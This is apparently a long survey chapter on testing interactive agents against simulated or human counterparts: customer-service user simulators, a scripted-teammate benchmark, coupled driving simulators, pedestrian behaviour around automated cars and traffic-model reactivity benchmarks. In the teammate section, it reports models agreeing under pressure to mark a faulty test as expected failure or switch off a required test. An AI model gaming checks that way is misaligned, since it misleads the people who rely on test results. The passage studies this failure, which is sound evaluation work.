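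The third simulator, BRIDGE, works in three steps. A language model first checks the assistant's reply for features such as a question or an ignored constraint. A fixed rule then selects the user's next action, such as answering the question, correcting the assistant or moving to the next topic. Finally, a language model writes the user's message. BRIDGE can therefore respond to the assistant while still steering the conversation towards the question the scenario is meant to test. A real bakery owner might give up halfway or accept the assistant's first warning, so the 36.5% pass rate among reactive simulated users isn't the true rate among people either.

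### When replay is good enough

Haznitrama and Oh (2026), in *Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation*, found that language models acting as interpreters scored much the same in scripted conversations as in live simulated ones. The models translated between two people who write in different languages and see only translations of each other's messages. In scripted mode, both people's lines came from a fixed six-turn transcript. In live mode, language models played both people and replied to the translations they received. A judge model checked each translation against a list of yes-or-no criteria for meaning, tone and social fit.

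Haznitrama and Oh made 12 comparisons between live and replay modes, using two interpreters and six language pairs. Only four differences were statistically significant. All four favoured live mode and involved language pairs that included Indonesian. They conclude that replay captures most of the same information and costs far less.

This is good evidence for interpreters that translate well. An interpreter doesn't ask questions or propose plans, so if it conveys the meaning, the counterpart will probably reply much as they would have replied to the original. In terms of the earlier formula for replay error, the counterpart hardly responds to differences between good translations.

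The result may not hold for poor interpreters, whose mistakes would send a real conversation off course. Both interpreters in the live comparison scored above 90% in scripted mode, while the two weakest systems in the study, which scored about 45% to 47%, were tested only with scripts. The two modes also used different conversations, and a difference that isn't statistically significant may still be real. Most importantly, Haznitrama and Oh compared averages. The averages for replay and reactive users in *TurnFlow* were also close, and only the transfer test showed how many individual verdicts changed.

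More generally, replay requires each recorded line to make sense whatever the agent has just said. In their survey of extended exchanges, Li and colleagues give MT-Bench as an example of static testing. It consists of 80 two-turn dialogues, and the second questions were written before any model had answered the first. A fixed request to rewrite the previous answer in a different style would work if the agent had given an answer, but not if it had used its first turn to ask what the user wanted.

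Replay is also useful for holding the user constant. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2027) tested whether a model's own earlier replies hurt its later ones. They took conversations in which the user reveals a task piece by piece, replaced each of the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer again. In tasks graded pass or fail, this turned 303 of 595 failures into passes and 195 of 1,329 passes into failures.

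If a simulator had written new user lines in response to "Acknowledged", nobody could have separated the effect of the model's replies from the effect of the new user lines. Some of the changes could still come from chance, since a model may answer differently on a second run. The researchers therefore reran 40 selected conversations without editing the history, and the edited versions scored clearly higher on average. They acknowledge that the method leaves out how users would have adapted to different replies.

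Replay should be good enough to test an interpreter, or a small software update that leaves most of the agent's replies unchanged. It is a poor way to test an agent that has to ask for missing information or persuade someone, because those abilities work by changing what the user says next.

### Simulated users compared with people

A reactive simulator can predict how an agent will do with people only if the simulator behaves as people do. Two studies tested this on τ-bench, a set of 165 customer service tasks. The agent helps a customer with a task such as changing a flight or returning a purchase, and can look up and edit database records. It passes if the final records are correct and it has told the customer everything the task requires. A language model normally plays the customer, following written instructions.

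Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, gave the same instructions to 451 people and to 31 language models simulating users. All of them talked to the same agent, which ran on GPT-5.2. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people. It had a higher success rate with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%.

The researchers call the simulated customers an "easy mode" for the agent. The table compares customers played by people with customers played by GPT-4o.

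| Share of the customer's messages that | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| are short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| are polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| switch to a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Simulated customers also tended to give more details at once, including names and order numbers, so the agent had less to find out. When something went wrong, they were more likely to try another approach and less likely to complain. One person, by contrast, wrote "This is ridiculous" and demanded to know why the agent couldn't waive the fees. The evidence on complaints is rough, because Zhou and colleagues counted certain words and phrases in all messages, not only in those that followed a mistake by the agent.

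A test in which every customer is cooperative can hide assumed deference in conversation, where the agent relies on the customer to prevent or fix misunderstandings. An agent that never checks which order the customer means, or that keeps going after a misunderstanding, will do well if every customer volunteers the order number and patiently corrects it.

Zhou and colleagues combined six measures of how closely simulated customers resemble people into an index from 0 to 100. Four concern how the customer talks, one compares the agent's success rates, and one compares the ratings that customers gave the agent afterwards. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while separate groups of people compared with each other in the same way scored 92.7. Models with more general ability weren't reliably better at playing a customer.

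Four models trained specifically to act like users or characters didn't match human users either. The agent succeeded less often with them than with people, apparently because they were bad at following the task's instructions. The agent's success rate alone can't show how well a simulator imitates people, because the simulator's mistakes can bring an inflated rate down to the human level.

Telling a simulator to act more like a person isn't an easy remedy. When the researchers gave GPT-5-mini a prompt based on their findings in a trial on 50 tasks, some of its habits moved closer to people's, but its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

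Replacing the simulator with people also doesn't correct the scoring. Participants thought the agent had handled their request successfully in 70.6% of the conversations that τ-bench marked as failures. They judged the result unsuccessful or only partly successful in a third of the conversations it marked as passes.

### Who the people are, and who made the mistake

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, tested a GPT-4o agent on 18 of the shop tasks with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They first compared simulators on all 115 shop tasks. The agent succeeded in 67.0% of tasks when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. In *TurnFlow*, replacing the language model inside BRIDGE changed each assistant's pass rate by at most four points. Pass rates may have varied less there because a fixed rule decides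 what the user does next, though the tasks were also different.

The 18 tasks were divided equally among six levels of difficulty, based on how many times the agent had completed each task in five runs with simulated customers, from none to all five. Its average with simulated customers was 50% by design. With American participants it was 45.2%, which is fairly close, but the rates at individual levels differed from the simulated ones by 15 points on average. With the participants, the agent completed 30.8% of the tasks it had never completed with a simulator, and only 39.0% of those it had completed in three runs out of five.

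Part of the surprise at the hardest level is probably due to chance. If the agent's true success rate on a task is 20%, it will fail five times in a row about a third of the time. So the agent was simply unlucky on some tasks at that level in the simulated runs, and those tasks would have looked easier in another five runs. Chance is a less convincing explanation for the drop from 60% to 39%.

The agent also did worse with some groups than with others, succeeding in 50.6% of tasks with white Americans who reported speaking Standard American English and 39.4% with Black Americans who reported speaking African American Vernacular English. The simulator's predictions were off by an average of 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. Differences between the four countries were small enough to be due to chance. Testing with a single simulated customer produces one success rate,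 so it can't show that a service works less well for some users.

Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with human customers and 45 with simulated ones to decide who caused each failure. They blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the failures with simulated customers but 24.5% of those with human customers. They blamed the human customer alone for 62.2% of the failures with human customers, for instance for misunderstanding the task or carrying out only part of it.

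This weakens the case for treating the human results as the truth. The participants were acting out somebody else's instructions, while real customers have no instructions to misread. Some of the gap between people and simulators may therefore come from role-play. But real customers do leave out details and misunderstand questions, and a good agent should notice when they have.

*Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), a University of Oxford study, shows how large the gap can become when the user has to work out what matters. Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical situations. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and decide what to do, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they would normally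 use at home, such as a search engine.

When the models received the full descriptions directly, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who used the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases and did no better than the control group. Transcripts showed problems on both sides. People left out important symptoms, and they often didn't include a relevant condition in their final answer even when a model had mentioned it.

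Bean and colleagues then had language models play the participants. These simulated participants named a relevant condition about 61% of the time, and their results predicted poorly where people would fail. A language model that has read the whole description tends to pass on the important details and recognise a good answer, the two steps at which people had trouble. The models in the study are now old, and newer ones may be better at drawing out missing symptoms, but a simulator that volunteers the symptoms can't be used to test this.

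### A teammate with fixed lines and a branching script

*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) uses a design between a fixed script and a free simulator. It tests how well an agent works in a team, for example whether it refuses a colleague's unsafe shortcut. One teammate in each test speaks only prewritten lines. Language models acting as judges give each of the agent's messages one of a few labels, such as "complies", "challenges" or "hedges", and the label determines the teammate's next line.

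In one task, the agent has to write a function without changing the tests that check it. One test is faulty because it expects two different answers for the same input. The scripted teammate, a technical lead who wants to release the software, asks the agent to mark the faulty test as an expected failure. If two judges label the reply "complies", the lead makes the change and the agent fails. After any other label, the lead tries the next argument. The lead first suggests a loophole that leaves the test file untouched, then offers to make the change personally. The agent passes if it never complies, reports the faulty test and doesn't claim that all the tests pass.

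This design shows whether an agent gives in and which argument was enough. Every agent faces the same arguments in the same order, and none can avoid them by changing the subject. Each task also has a version in which the agent works alone with all the facts and one in which the teammate behaves well, which helps to separate poor teamwork from an inability to do the task.

The evaluator can also change one feature at a time. When a single teammate asked Claude Opus 5.5 to approve switching off a required test, it agreed in 22% of runs. When 16 teammates backed the request, it agreed in 43%. When 15 of those 16 were neutral instead, it agreed in 8%, so the size of the team did not cause the increase.

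The design depends on accurate labels. Two people each labelled 20 messages without seeing the judges' choices and agreed with the judges on 33 of the 40. Wu and colleagues checked the seven disagreements and found that two had affected the result. In both, the judges gave an agent credit for something it had only hinted at, and the teammate gave way.

Even accurate labels leave out most of what the agent says. A strong argument and a clumsy one may both be labelled "challenges" and get the same reply. The teammate can't accept a compromise that the script's author didn't foresee, or adopt the agent's way of describing a problem, as the language models in the maze experiments did with each other. With four labels and three rounds, a script would need 64 endings to treat every path separately, so authors have to merge most of them.

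This is a particular problem in the negotiation tasks. In one, the agent and a teammate divide food, water and firewood for a camping trip, and the agent's goal is to maximize their combined score. Claude Opus 5.5 proposed the best split, worth 39 points, but accepted one worth 37 when the teammate threatened to walk away. Five leading models found the best split every time when working alone and in 84% of runs with a normal teammate. With a teammate who pushed and threatened, they fully met the criteria in 14% of runs, although their deals kept 95% of the available points on average.

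Giving up two points to save an agreement may be a mistake or good judgement, depending on whether the teammate would have left. A person might have been bluffing, or might have stayed for a little more firewood. In a scripted test, the test's author decides what happens to an agent that stands firm. If the scripted teammate always backs down, an agent that never compromises will get a high score.

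## Driving studies with people as counterparts

A scripted counterpart can make only the moves its author foresaw, so an obvious alternative is to have a person play the part. Driving researchers have long used simulators, but usually only one person drives and a computer controls the rest of the traffic. In *Looking for an out*, Johnson, Engström and colleagues (2025) used a simulator to study how drivers choose and carry out evasive manoeuvres. In *Behavioral accident avoidance science*, Hancock and de Ridder (2003) point out that the programmed cars in such studies either follow preset paths or avoid collisions by a rule that represents "a programmer's view of avoidance behavior".

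This design measures how people react when another car brakes, speeds up or holds its course, which is useful for building simulated drivers. In *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps* (2026), drivers met an automated car that always yielded, never yielded or yielded depending on the situation. In one scenario, they accelerated earlier when the car always yielded.

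When two drivers negotiate, each responds to the other's last move. They may both slow down, both wait and both set off again. A programmed car responds this way only if someone wrote that behaviour into it, so an experiment with one can't show how two people would have resolved the situation. Researchers need a *coupled simulator* to study that, in which two people drive in the same virtual scene.

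### Two drivers on a collision course

Hancock and de Ridder connected two full-size cars, each with its own screen, and recruited 46 people to drive them in pairs. Neither driver knew that the other car had a person in it. In the first scene, the two cars approached an intersection where buildings hid them from each other. In the second, each participant drove up a hill in the middle lane of what looked like a one-way road, and the other car came over the top in the same lane.

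The intersection produced few conflicts because people drove at different speeds. The researchers dropped four pairs whose speeds differed by more than 30 km/h, but the closest distance between the cars in the other 13 pairs still averaged 19 metres. Most drivers took a foot off the accelerator and waited to see what would happen, and only six of the 26 braked.

The hill worked much better. In the 16 pairs the researchers analysed, the drivers saw each other for about 1.2 seconds on average. Of the 32 drivers, 17 swerved left, 14 swerved right and one didn't swerve. Eight pairs collided.

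Two cars that meet head-on get past each other if both drivers swerve to their own right or both to their own left. If each driver picks a side at random, they will end up on the same side of the road half the time, which would explain eight collisions in 16, although some drivers may also have swerved too late. This problem would not have appeared with a programmed car that stayed in the middle lane, because a driver could get past it by swerving either way. Hancock and de Ridder recommend teaching everyone to swerve right, or left in countries that drive on the left.

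The best evidence of mutual adjustment comes from one pair, analysed separately. One driver was much faster, so the two saw each other for several seconds. One of them steered right, saw the other car come the same way, and steered left. This driver reported, "The car appeared to follow me." In the other pairs, the two drivers' reaction times were closely correlated (0.95), which the researchers take as a sign of linked behaviour. But the two cars came into view of each other over the hill at the same moment, so both drivers may simply have reacted to the same event.

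If a participant failed to turn up, an experimenter drove the second car at a constant 45 mph and did nothing to avoid a crash. This suggests a good control for any coupled study. Researchers could run the same scene with a second participant and with a driver who never responds. Any difference in the first driver's behaviour after the initial reaction must then come from the second driver's responses.

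### Who goes first in a merge

Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2023), in *Merging in a Coupled Driving Simulator*, gave drivers more time and controlled how each conflict began. Nine pairs of drivers watched two cars from above on a screen as two lanes merged into one. They could accelerate and brake but not steer. The drivers took control as the cars left a tunnel, and the cars would collide at the merge point if neither changed speed.

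Nobody had the right of way. The researchers told participants to keep their initial speed but avoid a crash. The steering wheel vibrated if they strayed from that speed, and they had to wait 20 seconds after a collision.

The researchers varied the speed difference and the *projected headway*, which is how far ahead one car would be at the merge point if both kept their speed. Each pair drove 11 combinations ten times, for 990 merges in all. With $h$ as the left driver's projected headway in metres and $v$ as the left driver's extra speed in metres per second, the fitted chance $P$ that the left driver goes first is

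$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P}=-0.32+1.15\,h-3.41\,v$$

| Left driver's position at the start | Fitted chance of going first |
|---|---|
| Level, same speed | 42% |
| 4 m projected headway, same speed | 99% |
| 4 m projected headway, 0.8 m/s faster | 82% |
| Level at the merge point, 0.8 m/s faster | 5% |

The first figure is below 50% only because of a small bias towards the right driver, which could be chance. The cars' starting positions explain the last figure, which looks odd if we expect the faster driver to go first. If two cars are due at the merge point together, the faster one is further back when the drivers take control, and the driver in front usually stays in front.

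In five of the ten uneven conditions, the same side went first in every merge that didn't end in a collision. Individual temperament seems to matter mainly when the start is nearly even. An evaluator testing whether an agent can negotiate should therefore use nearly even starts, because a simple rule can predict the outcome of uneven ones.

Siebinga and colleagues also measured how long the drivers took to get off their collision course. According to their fitted model, this took about 1.6 seconds from an even start and 0.6 seconds when the driver who went first had a projected headway of four metres. There were 28 collisions, or 2.8% of merges. The even start had the most, with five in 90 merges.

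In most successful merges, one driver sped up and the other slowed down almost as soon as they gained control. They had apparently worked out who should go first while watching the cars in the tunnel. They then held the pedal steady until something made them reconsider. This behavior fits poorly with planners that assume a human continually computes the best reply, such as the influence-aware planners described earlier. Siebinga and colleagues advise caution when using such models to predict drivers.

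The easy agreement between drivers may partly reflect practice. Each pair merged 110 times and knew it was facing the same opponent, so the two could learn each other's habits, much as agents that train together do. The researchers suggest mixing the pairs at random. The 990 merges also come from only 18 people.

### Telling mutual adjustment from a one-sided reaction

*Defining interactions* (Markkula, Madigan and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes interactions from space-sharing conflicts. A *space-sharing conflict* is a situation in which an observer can reasonably infer that two or more road users intend to occupy the same space at the same time in the near future. It becomes an *interaction* when at least two of them appear to behave differently because of the conflict. If a pedestrian waits for a car whose driver doesn't slow down or pay any noticeable attention, only the pedestrian has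 adapted, so it isn't an interaction. By the same standard, an ego vehicle can't interact with a replayed car, because the replayed car can't adapt to it.

To apply the definition to a recording, a researcher must estimate what each road user would have done without the conflict. Suppose that cars A and B are each 40 metres from a merge point, where cars with a clear road normally travel at 10 m/s, and that any change of speed is instant.

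| | Car A | Car B | Time between arrivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither adjusts | 10 m/s, arrives after 4.0 s | 10 m/s, arrives after 4.0 s | 0 s |
| Only B adjusts | 10 m/s, arrives after 4.0 s | 8 m/s, arrives after 5.0 s | 1.0 s |
| Both adjust | 11.1 m/s, arrives after 3.6 s | 8.7 m/s, arrives after 4.6 s | 1.0 s |

The last two merges have the same winner and the same safety margin. Only a comparison of each car's speed with its normal speed at that spot shows that A helped in just one of them.

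Drivers can seem to be adjusting to each other when they are reacting to something else. A may speed up because the speed limit rises, and B may slow down for a bend. Recordings of cars passing the same spot with no other cars nearby help to rule these causes out. If A speeds up half a second or more after B begins to slow, A is probably responding to B. But in the coupled merges both drivers often acted at once, so researchers can't tell from timing alone who was responding to whom. To find out, they would have to repeat the scene with a different counterpart, which is possible in a simulator but not with traffic data.

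A driver who holds a steady speed may also be taking part in the interaction. Markkula and colleagues give the example of a driver who has seen a pedestrian and deliberately avoids looking again, to signal that the car won't yield. Researchers can't detect this from positions and speeds, so some studies may need eye-movement data. At the least, they need more detail than the time someone started to cross. *Modelling Pedestrian Behaviour in Autonomous Vehicle Encounters Using Naturalistic Dataset* (2026), for instance, models the small changes of movement that pedestrians make throughout the crossing.

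### How people behave around automated cars

People may treat an automated car differently from one with a human driver. Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues (2016) studied this in *Ghost Driver*, before driverless cars were legal on California's public streets. They hid a driver inside a costume shaped like a car seat, added fake sensors and a "Stanford Autonomous Car" sticker to the car, and drove it around the Stanford campus. Of 30 people they interviewed afterwards, 26 thought the car was driving itself.

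The researchers filmed 67 people near the car, 49 at a crosswalk and 18 at a traffic circle. Nearly all behaved normally. Two walked around the car to avoid passing in front of it, both on a day when the driver deliberately stopped late and then started forward again. That is 3% of the sample, but with so few people, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4% to 10%.

This method tests what people do when they believe a car is automated, but not how they respond to the way automated cars drive, because a human was driving and could react as a human would. The setting also matters because the people were on a Silicon Valley campus, many were curious about the car, and most probably encountered it only once.

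Later studies used larger samples. *On-Road and Online Studies to Investigate Beliefs and Behaviors* (2020) observed 130 pedestrians in the Netherlands and found that they changed their behaviour around a car whose driver was hidden. Large, Hallewell and colleagues studied 520 pedestrians in *I, AV*.

Simulated crossings and surveys give mixed results about whether pedestrians become bolder or more careful around automated vehicles. *Wait or cross?* (2026) describes two such studies. In a 2021 virtual-reality experiment in Leeds with 20 participants, those who believed a vehicle was automated were less likely to cross in front of it. In a 2024 survey of 589 people in China, those who trusted automated vehicles more were more willing to cross. The two findings are compatible if the Leeds participants had little trust in the technology, though that experiment found no significant link between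 trust and crossing.

Traffic can also change without anyone changing how they drive. In the simulator experiment of *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps* (2026), drivers spent 28.5% of their following time at short gaps when there were few automated trucks and 18.1% when there were many. The share fell because they spent more time behind trucks, where they always kept a longer gap, and not because they had become more cautious.

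In the largest recent comparison on real roads, *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026) searched Waymo's published recordings for human drivers moving into the lane just ahead of another vehicle. They found 706 such cut-ins in front of Waymo's cars and 3,172 in front of human-driven ones.

| | In front of a Waymo car | In front of a human driver |
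|---|---|---|
| Median gap | 7.58 m | 9.57 m |
| Gaps under 10 m | 68.0% | 51.8% |
| Gaps under 5 m | 9.1% | 14.4% |

The cut-ins in front of Waymo's cars happened at higher speeds, but the difference remained (7.51 against 9.25 metres) when the researchers compared only cases with similar speeds. Alhuraish and colleagues suggest that drivers may be exploiting a car that won't try to block them, or may have correctly learned that it brakes smoothly and reliably. The lower share of gaps under five metres doesn't fit a simple explanation based on bullying.

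However, the two-metre difference is suggestive at best, because the data have problems. The paper describes the drivers who cut in as typically faster than the Waymo car, but also reports that the Waymo car was at least as fast in 91.4% of cases. Relative speed matters because a short gap is less dangerous if it is growing. The median smallest distance during the manoeuvre, 12.1 metres, is also larger than the median gap at one moment within it, which is impossible if both use the same measure. *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic* (2025) draws no conclusions from the same dataset because of its inaccuracies.

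### Playing chicken with a car that always stops

In *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, Adam Millard-Ball of the University of California, Santa Cruz, argues that pedestrians will learn to take advantage of automated cars. Millard-Ball compares a crosswalk to the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Pedestrians usually give way today, even when they have priority, because the driver might be drunk or distracted. An automated car will be neither, and it will obey the law, so pedestrians can step out whenever it has room to brake.

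The following invented numbers show how the argument works. Suppose waiting delays either side by 10 seconds, and each would give up a million seconds, or about 12 days, to avoid a collision. In each cell, the pedestrian's result comes first and the car's second.

| | Car keeps going | Car stops |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crosses | −1,000,000, −1,000,000 | 0, −10 |
| Pedestrian waits | −10, 0 | −10, −10 |

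Two outcomes are stable, meaning neither side could do better by changing its choice alone. Either the pedestrian crosses and the car stops, or the pedestrian waits and the car goes. If everyone knows the car will stop, only the first outcome remains.

If the car fails to stop with probability $q$, stepping out costs the pedestrian $1{,}000{,}000\,q$ seconds on average. That is better than waiting when

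$$1{,}000{,}000\,q<10,\quad\text{that is,}\quad q<\tfrac{1}{100{,}000}$$

Suppose a pedestrian treats being hit as equivalent to losing a million seconds. If one human driver in 1,000 fails to stop, the expected loss from stepping out is 1,000 seconds, so the pedestrian waits. With an automated car that fails to stop once in a million times, the expected loss is one second, so the pedestrian crosses. An automated car that meets 30 such pedestrians on a trip loses five minutes, or 10 seconds for each.

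According to The Drive's *Pedestrians could bully self-driving cars into traffic jam hell*, Millard-Ball acknowledges that the pedestrian also has to know which kind of car is coming. If the two kinds look the same, stepping out is worthwhile only when more than about 99% of cars are automated. This seems to matter in practice. In a field experiment described in *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic*, drivers following an automated car behaved differently only when they could see that it was automated.

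Programming the car never to stop isn't a solution. *Strategically Robust Game Theory via Optimal Transport* (2025) analyses a similar game between an automated car and a family at the roadside. The car does best if it keeps its speed and the family waits, but keeping its speed quickly becomes a bad plan if there is even a small chance that the family crosses.

*Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (Soni and Fox, 2026) tested a compromise on a real vehicle, a small automated car. At each step, the car chose at random between full and half speed, and was more likely to slow down as the pedestrian got closer. It was never certain to yield, so the pedestrian couldn't rely on it to do so. Twenty-seven people each crossed its path 20 times.

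The pedestrians won 57% of the conflicts, but the experimenter moved the car's starting point after each crossing to keep the contests close, so this figure doesn't estimate how often they would win on a street. The pedestrians yielded more as the car got nearer, as the game predicts, but the best fit implied that they valued avoiding a clash at only three seconds of time. Soni and Fox think that people were avoiding uncomfortable closeness as well as a collision. The car's top speed was 0.2 m/s, and everyone knew that a person on board could stop it.

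That person had to make three emergency stops. The pedestrians involved knew that something would stop the car. They said afterwards that they had deliberately tested the operator and wouldn't have been so aggressive without this protection. This is direct evidence for Millard-Ball's mechanism, though from only a few people.

The hidden-driver study at Stanford provides little evidence for or against the argument, because pedestrians already had priority at that crosswalk, so walking in front of the car took no advantage of it. *Understanding interactions between automated road transport systems* reports field observations of automated shuttles in which pedestrians and cyclists generally left as much space as they could, although cyclists rode close alongside where the road was narrow. People may be cautious around these vehicles at first and become bolder with experience.

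If so, this is exploitation of yielding with the roles reversed, because the counterpart learns that the agent under test always gives way. A study in which each person meets the car only once can't detect this, because people have no chance to learn from earlier encounters, just as a frozen population never learns to punish a defector. A better study would have the same people cross in front of the car for weeks, with one group facing a car that always stops and another facing one that sometimes goes first, and compare how each group's behaviour changed.

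### Real danger and programmed targets

Such a study would be hard to run safely. Soni and Fox slowed their car to a crawl and made pedestrians place one foot on every tile, which cut their walking speed to between a third and a quarter of normal. In the merging simulator, the worst outcome was a 20-second wait. People may take risks under these conditions that they would never take on a road. Making the danger more convincing also raises ethical problems. Hancock and de Ridder had to surprise their participants with an oncoming car, and Rothenbücher and colleagues filmed people who didn't know they were in an experiment.

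Track tests with soft dummy cars and mannequins can run at real speeds and test things that a simulator can only imitate, such as whether the vehicle's sensors detect the target in time and whether its tyres grip. But a target on a programmed path doesn't respond to what the vehicle does. Hancock and de Ridder make the same criticism of older experiments in which drivers had to avoid obstacles with preset movements.

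A programmed target's inability to respond is an advantage in some tests. In the hold-course test for assumed deference, for example, the target can stand in for a driver who never slows down. The evaluator can then use coupled simulators for close contests, where the outcome depends on how two people respond to each other.

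## Checking that a simulated counterpart responds properly

A coupled simulator needs two people for every run, so evaluators who want thousands of runs have to use simulated drivers instead. They need to know whether those drivers respond as people would. Developers usually check how closely their simulated traffic resembles recorded traffic, but simulated drivers can pass that check without responding properly to others.

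### What a realism score measures

The best-known measure of how closely simulated traffic resembles real traffic comes from a public contest that Waymo started in 2023. *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) explains that replayed cars behave much more aggressively than real drivers, while IDM cars are "overly accommodating". The contest rewards traffic that falls between these extremes and matches the range of behaviour in real traffic.

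Each entrant gets one second of recorded traffic and simulates 32 versions of the next eight seconds. The organisers have only one recording of what really happened next, so they measure how probable the simulated versions make it. For a feature such as a car's speed, they sort the 32 simulated values at each time step into a histogram. If 24 of them fall in the same bin as the recorded speed, the recorded speed has a probability of about 0.75. With $p_t$ as this probability at step $t$, the score for the feature is

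$$m=\exp\Big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_t\Big)$$

The overall score is a weighted average over features such as acceleration, distance to the nearest object, collisions and leaving the road.

Entrants also have to simulate the ego vehicle. The current rules, in Waymo's *Sim Agents*, require the ego's model to be separate from the model of the other traffic, so that someone could in principle replace the ego later. But the contest never does this, so each traffic model is tested only with an ego model supplied by the same entrant.

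In the hypothetical set of 100 merges from the discussion of assumed deference, the driver on the main road eased off early in 60, and the merging human rarely went first in the rest. An entrant could match these recorded merges with a simulated main-road driver that ignores the merging car completely. This driver would ease off in a random 60% of runs, and the simulated ego would watch and go first almost only when that happened. If a planner that always pulls out then replaced the ego, the driver would still not ease off in 40% of runs.

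The score can also penalize good driving. *SPACER* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) describes a scene in which the recorded car turned into a car park and the simulated one drove straight on. The simulated car never left the road, but it scored low for staying on the road because it hadn't done what the recorded car did. In another scene, sensor errors made two recorded cars appear to collide, so simulated cars that kept apart lost points.

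### Taking the ego vehicle away from the model

The simplest way to find out whether a traffic model depends on controlling the ego vehicle is to take that control away. In *Beyond Simulation*, Schofield, Elmahgiubi and colleagues (2025) ran 4,393 scenes once with the model driving every vehicle and once with the ego repeating its recorded path while the model drove the others. The second version should be easy, because the ego does exactly what a human did in the same situation.

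The researchers counted the model as confused if its realism score fell by more than 0.05 when it lost control of the ego. They scored each scene with and without the ego, and a fall that large in either score was enough.

| Traffic model | Realism score when driving every vehicle | Scenes in which it was confused |
|---|---|---|
| TrafficBots V1.5 | 0.662 | 16.7% |
| GUMP | 0.702 | 35.6% |
| SMART | 0.746 | 0.6% |

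GUMP had a better realism score than TrafficBots but was confused twice as often. In one scene, TrafficBots drove both the ego and the car behind it through a junction without slowing. In the recording, the human had stopped when the light turned yellow. When the ego stopped as the human had, the car behind kept going and hit it. A planner trained in this traffic would learn not to stop for yellow lights.

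TrafficBots and GUMP learned by simulating whole scenes in which they controlled every vehicle. Their problem resembles that of cooks who train together and then can't work with a stranger. SMART learned to predict each next step from recorded movements, so its training did not make it rely on controlling every vehicle.

Schofield and colleagues then retrained TrafficBots, giving each vehicle a 10% chance of following its recording. The confusion rate fell from 16.7% to 7.2%, and the realism score barely changed, from 0.662 to 0.655. The contest's usual choice of which vehicles to score can hide the problem. When the researchers also scored the vehicles that directly affected the ego's driving, the original TrafficBots was confused in 24.8% of scenes.

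When the ego vehicle follows its recorded path, a traffic model can pass the test without being able to respond to it. Pure log replay would score perfectly, because the recorded traffic already fits that path. To test whether the model responds, the evaluator has to send the ego vehicle off the path the human driver took.

One way to check whether simulated cars respond properly is to have an outside planner drive the ego car. *AutoWorld* (2026) did this on nuPlan with a rule-based planner and a learned one. The ego's collision rates were 10.5% and 13.1% in AutoWorld's traffic, against 34.5% and 38.3% in traffic from Nexus, an earlier model. This large gap suggests that AutoWorld's cars are better at avoiding the ego. But a planner can cause collisions itself, and in many scenes it may drive so much like the recorded human driver that the simulated cars don't need to respond.

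### ReactSim-Bench

*ReactSim-Bench*, published in June 2026, uses ego paths chosen to require a response from the other vehicles. Each path had to differ clearly from the recorded one, and a real car had to be able to follow it without leaving the road. The path also had to create a conflict if the other vehicles repeated their recordings, but one that they could avoid by driving sensibly.

The developers found such paths in four steps:

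1. They searched nuPlan for scenes in which other vehicles were near the ego or on course to meet it.
2. They ran Diffusion Planner 16 times in each scene. They had removed its route information and increased its randomness so that it would propose a variety of paths.
3. A program discarded paths that were too close to the recording, left the road, were physically impossible or involved too little interaction. It also discarded those that drove into stationary or slow vehicles, since no response could prevent that.
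4. People checked the remaining paths and kept at most one per scene.

This left 2,636 scenes, each with one second of history and eight seconds of simulation. The ego mainly changes its speed in 937 of them, moves sideways (for example, by changing lanes) in 900, and heads in a different direction in 799.

The developers then replayed the recorded traffic around the new ego paths. The ego collided with at least one vehicle in 83.46% of scenes, and in 98.14% some vehicle came within half a second of hitting it. So nearly every scene requires some response, although in about one in six there would be no collision even if the other drivers ignored the ego.

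During the test, the ego follows its new path whatever happens. The traffic model controls the other vehicles and is given only the ego's motion so far. The main measure is the number of vehicles per scene that hit the ego and are at fault, and another counts those that come within half a second of hitting it. Further measures cover collisions between other vehicles, leaving the road, driving the wrong way, and acceleration or steering beyond what a car can do.

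The table compares these collisions with the same models' results when they also drive the ego vehicle. The second column gives the average distance from the recorded positions when the model drives every vehicle. The last column gives the share of time steps in which vehicles accelerate or brake at more than 6 m/s².

| Traffic model | Distance from recording | Collisions per scene, model drives ego | Collisions per scene, new ego path | Extreme acceleration or braking, new ego path |
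|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log replay | | | 0.983 | 0.2% |
| MTR | 2.55 m | 0.078 | 0.146 | 0.6% |
| CTG | 1.94 m | 0.253 | 0.620 | 10.9% |
| VBD | 1.16 m | 0.082 | 0.228 | 0.0% |
| SMART | 0.80 m | 0.013 | 0.142 | 9.7% |
| CATK | 0.80 m | 0.010 | 0.143 | 10.3% |
| TrajTok | 0.83 m | 0.010 | 0.141 | 3.2% |

Every learned model did much better than replay, so they all respond to some extent. SMART was almost never confused in the test by Schofield and colleagues, but here its cars hit the ego about once every seven scenes, 11 times as often as when SMART drove the ego. Some of the increase must come from the ego paths, which the developers chose to cause conflicts, but a model that had only learned to reproduce recordings would also produce this pattern.

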